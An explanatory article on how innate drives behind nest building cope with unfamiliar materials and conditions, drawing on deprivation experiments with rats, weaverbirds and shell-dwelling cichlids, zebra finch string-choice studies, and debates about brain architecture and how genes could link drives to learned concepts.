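# How innate drives work with materials and conditions evolution never met

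## What an innate drive has to specify

Many animals build, feed, follow a parent or look for shelter without having to learn that these things are worth doing. Natural selection shaped the motivations behind this behaviour in particular places, with particular materials available. Conditions have since changed for many species, often because of people and often faster than the motivations could evolve. Experimenters have also changed conditions on purpose to find out what the motivations consist of.

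Zebra finches, small Australian songbirds, will build nests with string. String is a human product, so selection cannot have favoured finches that handled it well. The genes might instead specify a class of material broad enough to include string, such as anything long, thin and bendable. They might specify almost nothing about material and leave the choice to experience. Or they might specify how a nest should feel from the inside, in which case any material that produces the right feel will do. How a finch responds to another new material would depend on which of these is true.

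An *innate drive* is a motivation, together with the circuits behind it, that develops without the animal having to learn its goal. The definition covers only the goal, so an animal may still need weeks of practice to pursue it well, and the drive may not appear at all unless the animal develops normally. In the 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Lehrman made a related point in criticizing the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, who had attributed the pecking of newly hatched chicks to instinct. Lehrman cited work by Zing-Yang Kuo that traced pecking back to movements the chick makes inside the egg. He argued that calling a behaviour "innate" does not explain how it develops, which is still a fair warning.

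The *function* of a behaviour is the effect for which selection favoured it, such as keeping eggs warm. Evolution has no intentions, and the animal need not know the function. A behaviour has its function because ancestors that behaved this way left more surviving young as a result of that effect. Testing whether it still performs that function therefore requires measuring survival and breeding, but many studies measure neither. They record which material a bird took, how much of it, and whether a nest resulted. A neat nest of string might hold a brood as well as one of grass, or it might snare a nestling by the leg, and a researcher could not tell which from these records.

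A drive operates *off-distribution* when conditions are unlike those in which it evolved. (The term comes from machine learning, where it describes inputs unlike a system's training examples.) String in a cage is an obvious case, but a drive can also be off-distribution when no unfamiliar object is present. The neuroscientists Chen and Macosko (2026) point out in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate change has altered the relation between day length and plant growth, but the caribou still migrate by day length. Day length here is a *proxy*, a cue that accompanied the drive's function in the past and that the drive responds to in place of the function itself.

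Drives can hardly avoid using proxies for survival and reproduction. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that these outcomes come too late for an animal to learn from, since one that learned only from dying or failing to mate would have no life left in which to use the lesson. Food, warmth, play and exploration are therefore rewarding in themselves.

### Four parts of a drive

Breaking every drive into the same parts makes it easier to compare a finch with a rat or a beaver. The entries for the finch are a plausible sketch.

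| Part | What it is | Thermostat | Nest-building bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The stimulus or bodily state that starts the drive | The room falls below the set temperature | Breeding hormones, a mate, a site |
| Repertoire | The movements available without learning | Switching the boiler on | Picking up, carrying, tucking, pressing with the breast |
| Evaluator | The part that registers whether things are going well, and so guides action and learning | A thermometer reading, compared with the setting | Perhaps the feel of material in the bill and of the cup against the body |
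| Stop condition | What ends the behaviour | The room reaches the set temperature | A finished nest, or eggs in it |

The division is meant for comparing cases, not for describing anatomy. In a real brain, one circuit may well do two of these jobs.

Nothing in a thermostat refers to fuel. If someone replaces the oil boiler with a kind of heat pump invented after the thermostat was made, the room still reaches twenty degrees, because the evaluator measures the result, not how the heat was produced. But the thermostat is easy to fool, because it uses the temperature at one point on one wall as a proxy for the comfort of the people inside. A candle underneath it will keep the heating off while the far side of the room freezes.

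A bird whose evaluator registered how firm the nest cup was could build with string, much as the thermostat can work with the heat pump. If the bird's drive were only a trigger and a fixed sequence of movements, it would succeed only where string happened to behave like grass.

The condition that stops a behavior can also be independent of the result the behavior normally produces. *Not so Basic Instinct* (2026), a theoretical paper on how instinct and learning evolve together, gives the greylag goose's egg retrieval as an example of a fixed sequence. Once the goose has begun to retrieve a displaced egg, it carries the movement through to the end even if the egg disappears halfway. It stops when the movement is complete, whether or not an egg has reached the nest. The difference would seldom matter with ordinary eggs and no experimenter interfering.

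Evaluators are harder to define, partly because some of them contain learned material. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Asterisk describes dopamine neurons that respond to whether a note is closer to the memorised song or further from it, and an error signal that goes quiet when the bird sings to a mate. On this account, the urge to match the tutor is innate, but the bird learns the standard from the tutor's song.

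How much of all this should one expect genes to supply? Caddisfly larvae get a long way on inherited routines. They build underwater shelters from sand grains, plant fragments or bits of shell, sort the pieces by size and weight, and bind them with silk, all with a nervous system that weighs a fraction of a milligram. *Not so Basic Instinct* offers a small model of when selection should favour that arrangement. A task has *N* steps, of which *m* are innate. The animal learns each of the others with probability *q*, and it gains a benefit *B* only if it completes them all. Learning a step costs *l(q)*; carrying an innate step costs *g*. A mutation that makes one more step innate then has the selective advantage

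*s = B · q^(N−m−1) · (1 − q) + l(q) − g*

and it spreads when *s* is positive. The term with *B* is the gain in reliability, and *l(q)* is the learning cost that the animal saves.

Suppose there are five steps and *q* is 0.8. An animal that must learn all five completes the task about 33 per cent of the time. One innate step raises that to 41 per cent, four raise it to 80, and the fifth adds the remaining 20 points. With *q* constant, each step that becomes innate increases the gain from making the next one innate. Depending on the trade-offs, a population can end up with a mostly learned behaviour, a mostly innate one, or a mixture. According to the paper, selection should fix the components that are reusable and hard to learn, while the links specific to one task stay open to learning. For a nest, that might mean an inherited tucking movement and a learned preference for what to tuck.

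### The addressing problem

The model assumes that a gene can make any step innate. This is reasonable enough when the step is a movement, but much less clearly so when it is a reaction to a concept.

Mice run from a dark shape that expands in the upper part of their visual field, since such a shape is often a diving bird. In *Two subsystems*, the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that genes could not build this reflex out of the visual cortex. He thinks the cortex learns its patterns from whatever the animal sees. One of those patterns may correspond to expanding dark shapes, but nothing determines in advance which neurons will represent it, so genes cannot specify a connection to those neurons. The detector has to be somewhere with predictable wiring, and in mice it is apparently in the brainstem.

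"Twig" and "mother" raise the same difficulty if the animal has to learn them. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a human example. An acquaintance called Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid, and it stings. Your reaction depends on what you have learned about Rita, politics and how people insinuate things, and all of that knowledge has to connect to an innate desire to be liked. Saying that the genes wire the two together doesn't explain how. If the brain learns the connection instead, it needs a signal that separates right connections from wrong ones, and we still have to explain where that signal comes from.

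Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their designers want), based a general argument on this difficulty in 2022. Suppose engineers want a system to value trees, and the system will learn the concept of a tree during training. Nobody can write a program before training that reads out the concept, because nobody can say where in the network it will be or what form it will take. Turner argued that genes have the same limitation with a brain that hasn't learned anything yet. They can attach a reaction to signals from the retina, whose wiring is predictable, so they could specify a crude detector for cute faces. But they can't attach a reaction to the thought of death, or to the suspicion that somebody is running a scam. If people care about such things anyway, the concern must come from simpler innate circuitry combined with learning.

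Turner laid out three possibilities, at least one of which has to hold:

- Genes have overcome the problem, and AI designers could overcome it too.
- Genes have overcome it in a way that AI designers cannot copy.
- Genes cannot directly reach the great majority of the concepts and mental events that matter to people.

Turner defended the limit on genes against the objection that concepts may form in predictable places, citing people blind from birth, whose brains develop a dramatically different layout of functional areas. In most people, edge detectors form in much the same part of the cortex, shape detectors form further along, and the concept of a person may form in a predictable spot after that. A circuit that checked that spot would miss the concept in people blind from birth, and they would lose whatever concern for others the circuit normally supplies. Since blindness does not make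 people indifferent to one another, either no such circuit exists or it is not what makes people care.

That is a good argument against a fixed address, but a weaker one against a circuit that finds its target another way. For instance, a crude innate detector could stand in for the concept until learning has formed it. This idea is called proxy matching, and goslings are the usual example. Turner did not rule out such routes, and put the chance that genes reach several of these mental events at about 3 per cent.

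Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that this account starts too late in evolution. Genes were already guiding organisms towards food and mates and away from danger before any cortex existed, and they still do so in organisms with no neurons. They also direct the growth of a single cell into an elephant. By the time learning brains evolved, bodies already had many control systems with something like goals. On Kulveit's account, genes only had to feed the state of these older systems into the new brain through interoception, the sense of the body's interior, and fix certain values for the brain to maintain, such as not being hungry. They never had to locate "food" inside a *world model*, meaning what an animal has learned about how its surroundings work, because a brain that learns to predict its own bodily signals will connect its concepts to them. Kulveit suggested, for example,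 that thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers the evolutionarily old chemistry of fear.

Turner conceded that the older circuitry deserved more attention, but asked what evidence there was that the link extends to abstract concepts. Kulveit's example shows that a thought can set off a bodily reaction, but not how much of that connection is due to genes, so it doesn't settle the question. Kulveit's reply is fairly strong for animal drives, because many of them concern something the body registers at a fixed site. A shortage of salt is one such state, and experiments on rats that have never been short of salt before can test how it affects their response to a learned cue. A twig has no bodily state of its own, but a bird feels its stiffness in the bill through nerves whose position genes can specify.

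### A brain in two parts

Byrnes's approach to the addressing problem rests on the hypothesis that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that its early output is useless to the animal and becomes useful only through learning within a lifetime. Byrnes calls this part, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, the Learning Subsystem. The rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which holds a long list of specific rules that the genes supply. When an animal is undernourished, for example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus produces hunger, starts sending the cortex rewards for getting food, lowers fertility and growth, and dulls pain.

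The steering part of the brain is named for the signals it sends to the larger learning part, which shape what the learning part comes to pursue. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may run broadly similar learning algorithms, but only the squirrel's brainstem issues a reward for burying nuts. The steering part also needs its own sensory processing, which would explain why mammals process vision both in the visual cortex and in a brainstem structure called the superior colliculus. If Byrnes is right, a drive's trigger, evaluator and stop condition are mostly in the steering part, along with much of the repertoire, and the world model is in the learning part.

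Both subsystems, in simpler form, go back to the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago. This division can sound like the "triune brain" of the 1960s and 1970s, which stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one, but Byrnes rejects that model's evolutionary story. Neuroscientists have since discarded the model.

Chen and Macosko offer anatomical evidence for the theory. Recent atlases of the mouse brain sort its neurons by which genes are active in them, and the greatest variety of types is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons, but these belong to a small set of repeated types. We would expect this if the deep regions held many special-purpose circuits and the cortex held many copies of a general one. However, a cortex made of repeated cell types could still come with useful connections already in place.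 Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring their argument, so they did not arrive at the theory independently. Asterisk, though sympathetic, calls the theory far from validated in its details.

Neuroscientists dispute the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch. Van der Molen and colleagues (2025) found that neurons fire in ordered sequences in brain organoids, which are small pieces of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory without eyes, ears or a body. They attribute these sequences to an architecture laid down during development, not to experience. In its announcement, UC Santa Cruz (2025) went further, suggesting that the human brain comes preconfigured with instructions for dealing with the world. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki similarly holds that sensations do not build the brain's circuits and that the brain's own dynamics constrain how it sees and acts. *Moral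 considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* quotes him on this in connection with earlier organoid results.

Byrnes has a partial answer. The hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch allows any amount of innate architecture, as long as the cortex has to learn before its output helps the animal, so ordered firing in a dish is compatible with it. Animals whose eyelids experimenters had sewn shut are a harder case, because neurons in their visual cortex still respond selectively to lines at particular angles. But waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before an animal can see, and these might train the cortex without any light. Blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex, perhaps because it was learning from them, or perhaps only because it needs them to grow.

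The other disputed assumption is that the steering part itself does little learning. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2021), in *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning*, studied a population of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus of rats that usually encodes rewards. These neurons played no part in learning that a tone predicts a shock in rats with no relevant history, but they were important for learning about fear in rats with earlier experience of rewards. Sharpe (2023) argues that theorists have wrongly reduced the hypothalamus to a switch for innate behaviours, and that its lateral part is critical for learning about cues related to food. The review *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* also describes the region as vital to associative learning.

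Byrnes allows some change in the steering part, and Chen and Macosko compare it to updating a variable in a program, as when puberty or body fat alters the strength of a drive. That description doesn't fit Sharpe's rats well, because the change was in which neurons took part in learning about an outside event. If a rat's history with rewards can alter how its hypothalamus handles a tone, then experience may have partly shaped an adult animal's evaluator, and an experimenter who wants to isolate the innate part has to control what the animal encounters from birth.

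## Rats, weaverbirds and cichlids raised without building materials

Researchers usually control an animal's early experience by withholding one kind of experience from birth. In a *deprivation experiment*, they rear an animal without the thing that might teach it a behaviour, then supply that thing later and watch what the animal does. For example, they might raise a bird without grass and first give it some when it is an adult.

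If a bird raised without grass builds a normal nest straight away, it did not need practice with grass. It may still have needed other experience that nobody withheld, such as preening, handling food or sitting in the nest it hatched in. Failure is harder to interpret, because the bird may have lacked practice, an odd upbringing may have left it too frightened to build, or the test may have lacked something that normally starts the behaviour.

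Deprivation experiments also have a logical limit, which the philosophical paper *How not to identify innate behaviors* (1986) illustrates with the pecking of chicks. An experimenter can withhold the stimulus for a behaviour only if the behaviour has one, and if a chick pecks spontaneously, there is no stimulus to withhold.

Long before anyone ran such experiments, Darwin thought that a bird's first nest is as good as an experienced builder's, unlike the work of human hands, which takes practice to do well. Hall, Meddle and Healy (2015), in *From neurons to nests*, find that the experiments of the following eighty years gave his view relatively little support. Alfred Russel Wallace complained in 1867 that people always assumed nest building to be instinctive "without proof, and even against proof". Breen, Guillette and Healy (2016), in *What Can Nest-Building Birds Teach Us?*, consider his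 remark just as relevant today.

### Riess's rats

Wild rats line a hollow in the burrow floor with coarse plant material, lay grass, straw or leaves on it, and sometimes add a roof, according to *Nest building behaviour in male rats from three inbred strains* (Jegstrup, Vestergaard and Vach, 2005). Mothers also carry stray pups back to the nest. A standard 1950 handbook listed both nest building and pup retrieval as unlearned.

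Riess had questioned this three years earlier. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt describes Riess's experiment in a chapter of *Brain Mechanisms and Learning* (1961). Riess kept each rat alone in a wire-mesh cage from 21 days old, or in some cases 14, and fed it only powdered food, so that it never had a solid object to pick up. Once the rats had mated, Riess moved them to a wooden box and hung paper strips on its sides for them to build with. They built no nests. They scattered the paper over the floor and carried their young around without gathering them anywhere, and most of the pups died. Riess concluded that rats learn to build by handling solid objects as they grow up.

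This supported Lehrman's argument against dividing behaviour into innate and learned. Lorenz held that instinctive movements are rigid and that experience does not modify them, as Brigandt explains in *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*. Nest building in rats looked like a clear case, since any rat raised alone under ordinary conditions can do it. But those conditions include solid food, and Lehrman suggested that a rat might carry food and other objects to the place where it sleeps, and so learn that a heap of things there keeps it warm. An experimenter who withheld only straw and paper would overlook this opportunity to learn.

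Eibl-Eibesfeldt thought Riess's test was flawed because Riess had moved the rats to an unfamiliar box, and even a rat that has built many nests explores a strange place first. Eibl-Eibesfeldt also reared rats with nothing to carry, but he offered them the paper in their own cages, and they built with it. Without any practice, they picked up strips, carried them to the sleeping place, put them down, heaped them into a rim and patted the rim firm. But they ordered these steps poorly. An experienced rat gathers a good deal of material before it starts on the walls, while an inexperienced one might bring in a strip or two and then make the heaping and patting movements where there was no wall yet.

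So Riess's box probably failed to trigger the drive in rats that already had the repertoire. This removes his result as evidence that rats must learn to build, but it doesn't answer Lehrman's criticism. If a rat has to learn when to pat, experience helps to produce the finished behaviour, and calling the whole of it "innate" is misleading. Eibl-Eibesfeldt was defending only parts of the instinct, namely the fixed movement and the innate mechanism that releases it. He argued that these are real units and that researchers need both to study how learning combines them into useful behaviour.

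Neither side could rule out everything a pup might learn. Riess's rats were two or three weeks old when their isolation began, so they could already have learned something about nests from lying in one.

Later work on laboratory rats mostly agrees with Eibl-Eibesfeldt. Jegstrup and colleagues kept male rats of three inbred strains in pairs, in cages with a roofed wooden box that had two small entrances. They put straw and fine wood shavings outside the box. Rats that had never had nesting material built nests if they had the right stimuli. This test was gentler than Riess's because the cage floor was covered in wood chips, which rats can pick up. But it shows that males also build nests when there are no young to protect.

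It is less clear that practice improves a rat's nest. *Nest-building performance in rats* compared animals at two facilities and found that earlier experience with the material had no consistent effect on how complex their nests were. But the rats generally built poorly, and their scores changed a lot from day to day, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The faults Eibl-Eibesfeldt saw would also not show up in a score for the finished nest, because a rat that pats the air for a while can still build a decent one.

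Lorenz never gave up the division between innate and learned behaviour, but he drew it more carefully in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965). There he separated learning from processes that adapt behaviour to the needs of the moment without changing the underlying mechanism. For example, a person walking on a slope leans into it without learning anything. Experimenters can easily mistake this sort of adjustment for learning, particularly when an animal copes with an object it has never met before.

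### Weaverbirds and other birds in cages

A weaverbird's hanging grass nest requires more careful building than a rat's nest. The bird loops, tucks, winds and knots strips of grass with its bill. Nicholas and Elsie Collias reared young male village weaverbirds, an African species, without nest material, then tested which colours, lengths and degrees of stiffness the birds preferred and how well they could weave as adults.

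Reviewers agree that the deprived males wove worse than males that had grown up with material, and that they improved with time. They disagree about the males' preferences for materials. Breen and colleagues report that the deprived males preferred normal materials, whereas Hall and colleagues write that early experience significantly affected preferences as well as skill. Both accounts may be right, because Breen and colleagues are describing a single study from 1964 and Hall and colleagues a larger body of the Colliases' work.

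The disagreement matters because the preference is the closest thing here to an innate evaluator. On the model in *Not so Basic Instinct*, a bird might inherit the tucking movement and learn what to tuck. If Breen and colleagues are right, the weaverbird is closer to the reverse, since it prefers some materials without any experience of them but has to practise the stitches. This makes some sense, because a bird can feel at once whether a strip bends, and an inherited preference could rest on that feeling. Threading the strip through a loop depends on the strip, the loop and the angle of the bird's head, which vary too much for one fixed movement to work.

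Adult weaverbirds keep changing how they build. Breen and colleagues summarise field studies in which Walsh and coworkers watched southern masked weaverbirds, close relatives of the village weaverbird, make several nests in one season. Most of a male's building actions were not repeatable from nest to nest, and males would start a new nest before finishing the last. Walsh and coworkers found no fixed sequence of actions and no sign that the state of the half-built nest determined what the bird did next.

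Experiments on other birds give mixed results. According to Hall and colleagues, female canaries that grew up without nest material still built cup-shaped nests the first time they were given it. Male canaries did worse. In a 1958 study that Breen and colleagues describe, Robert Hinde reared males with no nest material, or with only half an hour's access a day. As adults they carried material in and out of the nest box, and some plucked out their own feathers to build with, which probably harmed them. These males had the motivation and some of the movements, but did not combine the movements to make a nest.

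The oldest of these experiments may be the most informative about how the steps of nest building fit together. In 1902 Scott reported that American robins given mud, grasses and rootlets for two years never built a normal nest. In the third year Scott added a round basket, and the females built in it. A pair of rose-breasted grosbeaks started and abandoned nests for two weeks, but when Scott gave them an artificial nest, they lined it and laid eggs in it. One pair is very little evidence, and captivity could explain the failures. Still, a cup seems to trigger lining even if the bird didn't make it. A drive organised this way can recover from a missing step if the surroundings happen to supply that step's result.

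### Cichlids that had never seen a shell

*Lamprologus ocellatus*, a small cichlid from Lake Tanganyika in East Africa, buries empty snail shells in the sand, then shelters and raises its young in them. Shells suit experiments that withhold a building material because each is a single object that a laboratory can copy, and a fish raised without one has few other chances to practise what it does with shells. Grätsch, Dorigo and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in *Cognitive ethology of nest building in a shell-dwelling cichlid*.

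The Max Planck Society's *How do shell-dwelling cichlids build the perfect nest?* (2026) describes steps that are always much the same. The fish inspects the shell and digs a pit with its mouth and body. It then grips the shell in its mouth and repeatedly turns it clockwise into the pit until the tip points down and the opening faces up. Finally, it flicks sand over the shell with rapid body movements until only the opening shows. The whole process takes about three hours on average.

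The researchers then raised cichlids in tanks without shells and gave them their first ones as adults. These fish went through the same steps, but clumsily, and took about 12 hours on average. They had two more sessions, ten days apart, and their third nest took about four and a half hours, still 50% longer than usual. When the researchers kept fish away from shells for a year and then returned them, the fish were as quick as in their third session, according to Nautilus' *How Do Fish Know How to Build Nests?* (2026).

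Total time is a rough measure of skill because it includes hesitation. Nautilus reports that some of the inexperienced fish took days to start, perhaps because they had never seen a shell and were wary of it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from losing that fear. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since Grätsch and colleagues describe the first attempts as uncoordinated and the later ones as finely tuned. They conclude that the attraction to shells and the appearance of the finished nest are innate, while coordination comes from practice.

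The shells in these experiments were 3D-printed, so a fish reared without shells was responding to a plastic object on its first encounter with one. The attraction therefore does not depend on the smell, mineral or surface of a real shell. Shape seems to be enough, at least for a fish that has never had a real shell to compare it with.

#### Templates and loops

Grätsch and colleagues explain the building as a chain of stimulus-response loops, in which each action changes the scene and the changed scene prompts the next action. A pit next to a shell might prompt the fish to pull the shell in. The fish can therefore go back a few steps if something dislodges the shell, or skip some of the digging if the shell is already lying in a hollow. The greylag goose, by contrast, carries on retrieving an egg after the egg has gone, because its next movement doesn't depend on how the scene has changed.

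They also think the fish has *templates*, stored images of how the work should look at each stage. The brain compares what the fish sees with the template, and any difference drives more work or a correction. In the terms used for other drives, the template would be part of the evaluator, and a match with the last template would be the stop condition.

Loops might be enough without templates. If every unfinished state prompts some action and the finished nest prompts none, the fish will stop at the right point without a stored image of the nest. The practice effect is a better argument for a template. The fish improve without demonstrations from other fish or food rewards from an experimenter, so something inside them must register which movements brought the nest closer to completion. A stored image could do this, but so could a cruder signal, such as how much of the shell still shows above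 the sand. One could test this by giving a fish a half-buried shell in a position that the normal sequence never produces. A fish with a template should work towards the usual result, whereas a fish with only the standard loops might have no response.

*The role of cognition in nesting* (2023) distinguishes nesting behaviour that may be simple reaction, needing no memory or computation, from cognition, which may improve those reactions over time. A cichlid's first nest could be mostly reaction, but its third can't be, because the fish has stored something from the first two and still retains it a year later.

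#### Mirror-image shells

These cichlids turn their shells clockwise into the sand, which suits the shells' right-handed coil. Left-coiling shells are extremely rare in nature, so Grätsch and colleagues printed mirror-image ones. After a short time, the fish switched to turning these anticlockwise. Genes evidently do not fix the direction of turning, and at most set an initial direction that the fish can change.

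The Max Planck Society says that the fish learned to change direction, but this may instead be one of Lorenz's adjustments of the moment. A fish that pushes whichever way the shell moves more easily would turn an ordinary shell clockwise and a mirror-image shell anticlockwise, with no change in its own mechanism. The delay at the start suggests some trial and error. A fish that had learned should turn its next mirror-image shell the right way from the first push, rather than having to feel its way again as a fish that was only following resistance would.

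Either way, the reversal is a good example of a drive working in conditions that selection had little chance to prepare the species for, since there were very few left-coiling shells. A fixed clockwise movement would have failed with the new shell. The fish succeeded because its movements depend on what the shell does, much as a thermostat can work with a heat pump because it responds to the room's temperature.

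The fish also live and raise young in printed plastic shells, at least in an aquarium. *Should I stay or should I go* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence, describes how Ash Parker and colleagues printed shells with one side open and set them against the glass so that they could watch a family inside. The species lays its eggs in shells, which protect the brood until the larvae can swim freely, and Parker used these "window" shells in a thesis on how mothers and larvae interact. However, an aquarium has no predators, and shells serve largely as protection from them.

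### What counts as a good shell

Cichlids may accept a plastic shell, but Grätsch and colleagues found that a shell must meet rigid geometric criteria before a fish will treat it as a possible home. These criteria are hard to identify with natural shells, because a longer shell is also wider and has a bigger opening, and a fish that picks it might care about any of the three.

Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, used 3D printing to vary the features of a shell separately. They studied *Neolamprologus multifasciatus*, another shell-dweller from the same lake and one of its smallest cichlids. In 113 shells from the lake bed, a single measure of overall size accounted for 90.6 per cent of the variation in length, width and opening. They scanned one intact shell and printed altered copies. Some copies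 were larger or smaller overall, and others differed only in length, only in the width of the opening, or only in the amount of damage, which they imitated with holes and a missing tip.

The experiment used eighty fish, forty of each sex, and assigned twenty to each feature. Each fish spent 20 hours in a tank with seven shells, in which its assigned feature ranged from three standard deviations below average to three above. Three other fish lived in a clear cylinder in the middle, because this species is highly social and behaves oddly alone. An observer then noted which shell the fish had settled in or near. Nearly all the fish were tested four times, with the shells in new positions each time, and the researchers fitted a curve to each fish's choices.

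| Feature | Most preferred value | Strength of preference | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intactness | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Overall size | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Length | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Width of opening | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The most preferred value is on a scale from −3 to +3, where zero is an average shell and higher numbers mean larger or less damaged ones. Strength is how steeply the preference curve falls from its peak, and tolerance is how wide a range of values the fish found nearly as good. The fish preferred large, intact shells. Length mattered more than the opening, and neither strength nor tolerance for the opening differed from what random choice would produce.

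Bose and colleagues suggest that shell length matters because a fish that can retreat further is harder for predators to reach. Predators sometimes push their heads into a shell, or seal their mouths over the opening and suck. Holes weaken the shell and give intruders another way in. Length and a lack of holes are therefore reasonable proxies for safety, but the study didn't test whether fish in longer shells survive better.

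The fish also tended to prefer the largest shells on offer, so the experiment found no upper limit to the preference. The longest printed shells were about 61 millimetres, only slightly longer than the longest of the 113 natural ones, at 60. In the lake, a preference for longer shells does no harm, because snails stop growing and large fish take the best shells anyway. Bose and colleagues propose printing still more exaggerated shells to find out whether the preference has a limit. If fish then chose shells too big to defend or keep clean, the preference would no longer lead them to good shells.

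This does not necessarily conflict with the rigid criteria that Grätsch and colleagues report, because the two studies measured different things in different species. A fish can refuse objects that aren't a certain shape and still prefer the biggest of those that are.

Bose and colleagues also let the fish choose between normal, right-coiling shells and mirror-image ones. All 20 females chose a shell, and 16 of them took the right-coiling one. Of 20 males, 14 made a choice, and 12 of those took the right-coiling shell. The fish had met only right-coiling shells before, so they may have preferred what they knew. Or the species may have evolved a bias over many generations in shells that coil one way. Rearing fish without shells could decide between these explanations, because such fish should have no preference if it comes from familiarity. Together with the fish that reversed their turning,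 these results show that an animal may manage well with something it would not have chosen.

### Where in the brain the innate part might be

If Byrnes is right about the two-part brain, the innate core of nest building should be mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and an animal should be able to build without much of its cortex. Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sue Hamilton destroyed the neocortex of newborn Syrian hamsters and reported in 1981 that the animals grew up to show the usual behaviour of their species, including nest building. Hamsters that also lost tissue nearer the midline, including part of the hippocampus, did not play and were poorer mothers. The experiment doesn't depend on MacLean's "triune brain" theory.

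The result is strong evidence that the neocortex doesn't store a nest plan. It is weaker evidence for Byrnes's division as a whole, because the hamsters that lost only neocortex kept their hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, which Byrnes also counts as learning from scratch.

Experiments on mice have come closer to finding what triggers nest building. In 2022 Thomas Topilko and colleagues found that nest building strongly activates a small group of midbrain neurons in pregnant mice. Destroying these neurons or changing their activity altered how the mice built, and without them progesterone, a hormone of pregnancy, did not have its effect on nesting. Through a circuit like this, a bodily state such as pregnancy could produce an urge to build before the litter arrives, but the circuit does not explain how a mouse can tell a good nest from a bad one.

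To find out which brain regions are active when birds build, Hall and colleagues let pairs of zebra finches build for 90 minutes and then examined their brains for Fos, a protein that accumulates in neurons after they have been active. This method lets the birds move freely, but Fos peaks between 50 minutes and two hours after the activity, so it can't show which neurons fired during which movement.

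Males that had picked up material more often had more Fos in all three sampled regions of the anterior motor pathway, a forebrain circuit that seems to organise and learn sequences of action. One of these regions is also active when pigeons peck buttons in an order that experimenters taught them. A finch building a nest may therefore be using a general circuit for sequences rather than one reserved for nests. This would fit the rats, which made the nest-building movements but not in the right order.

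The preoptic area, next to the hypothalamus, and parts of the neighbouring bed nucleus of the stria terminalis were more active in builders than in birds that did not build, but this activity did not rise with the amount of building. Hall and colleagues think it may reflect the breeding state that goes with nesting, or even the sight of the nest. In females, one part of the bed nucleus was more active the longer the bird had spent in the nest. This activity could be part of an evaluator that registers how the nest feels from the inside, although a correlation between Fos and time in the nest cannot establish this.

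Swantje Grätsch, who led the cichlid project, and colleagues found focused activity during building in the regions of the fish brain that correspond to the mammalian hippocampus and neocortex. Grätsch connects this activity with learning, remembering and adapting, and the fish do all three. However, the activity could come from the memory of earlier nests, from keeping track of where the shell and the pit are, or from the innate template itself, and only the last of these would count against Byrnes's view.

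Silencing these regions in a fish encountering its first shell would help distinguish the possibilities. If the fish still buried the shell with its tip down and its opening clear, the standard for a finished nest would have to be somewhere else. One candidate is the optic tectum, the fish's counterpart of the superior colliculus. Genes could specify the wiring of a shell detector there, much as they apparently do in mice for a detector of the expanding dark shapes that frighten them.

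## Zebra finches given string and coconut fibre

Zebra finches are much less particular about building materials than the cichlids, which accepted plastic only in the shape of a shell. In the wild, a male usually makes a hollow ball of stiff, dry grass stems. He may also use fine twigs, or nest in a cavity and build hardly any outer shell. In *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches*, Self, Camacho-Alpízar and colleagues (2026) report that a caged male will build with string, coconut fibre, wood chips, wire or strips of paper.

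This is one reason so much of the research on learning in nest building uses zebra finches. They also build all year round in the laboratory, as *Animal culture research should include avian nest construction* points out, and their young can breed at about three months old. If an experimenter takes away a finished nest, the male also starts another almost at once, according to *Adding the neuro to cognition*. The drive to build therefore seems to stop because there is a nest in front of the male, not because he has already built one.

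### Stiff and flexible string

*Physical cognition* (Bailey, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments on whether males learn which materials are structurally better. Ida Bailey and her coworkers gave a small nest-box and 100 pieces of cotton string, each 15 cm long, to each of 24 pairs that had never bred. Thirteen males got flexible string and eleven got slightly stiffer string. When the researchers hung a piece of each over a wire, the ends of the stiffer string were 12.5 cm apart and those of the flexible string 11.5 cm. They then put out both kinds and recorded the first ten pieces that each male took to his nest.

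Next, each pair built a complete nest from one kind of string and tried to breed in it. The males took the choice test again after their young had left. Their sons grew up in cages with nest-boxes and one kind of string. The sons took the test before building their first nest and again after building with 100 pieces.

| Who took the test, and when | Share of stiff string chosen after experience with flexible string | After experience with stiff string |
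|---|---|---|
| Adults, after 100 pieces | 88% | 49% |
| The same adults, after a complete nest | 89% (both groups together) | 89% (both groups together) |
| Their sons, before building a nest | 79% | 89% |
| Their sons, after 100 pieces | 92% | 77% |

A taste for variety could explain only some of these figures. After 100 pieces, adults that had used flexible string preferred the stiff kind, while those that had used stiff string had no preference. But males that built a whole nest with stiff string increased their preference for it by 20 percentage points on average, and males that built with flexible string shifted towards stiff string by 18. If the males had only wanted a change, those that had just used hundreds of pieces of stiff string would not have come to prefer it. The shift was larger in males that had used more pieces, but the males determined how many they used, so some other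 difference between them could explain this.

Stiff string did make roofs easier to build. Fourteen males built a roof out of string, as wild zebra finches often do with grass. By the time the roof first appeared, the six using stiff string had added an average of 469 pieces, and the eight using flexible string had added 800. The total number of pieces in a nest did not clearly differ, at 607 for stiff string and 700 for flexible. But the total is a poor measure of how much string a nest needs, because the researchers supplied up to 100 new pieces a day until the female laid. A male whose mate was slow to lay could keep adding string to a nest that was already good enough.

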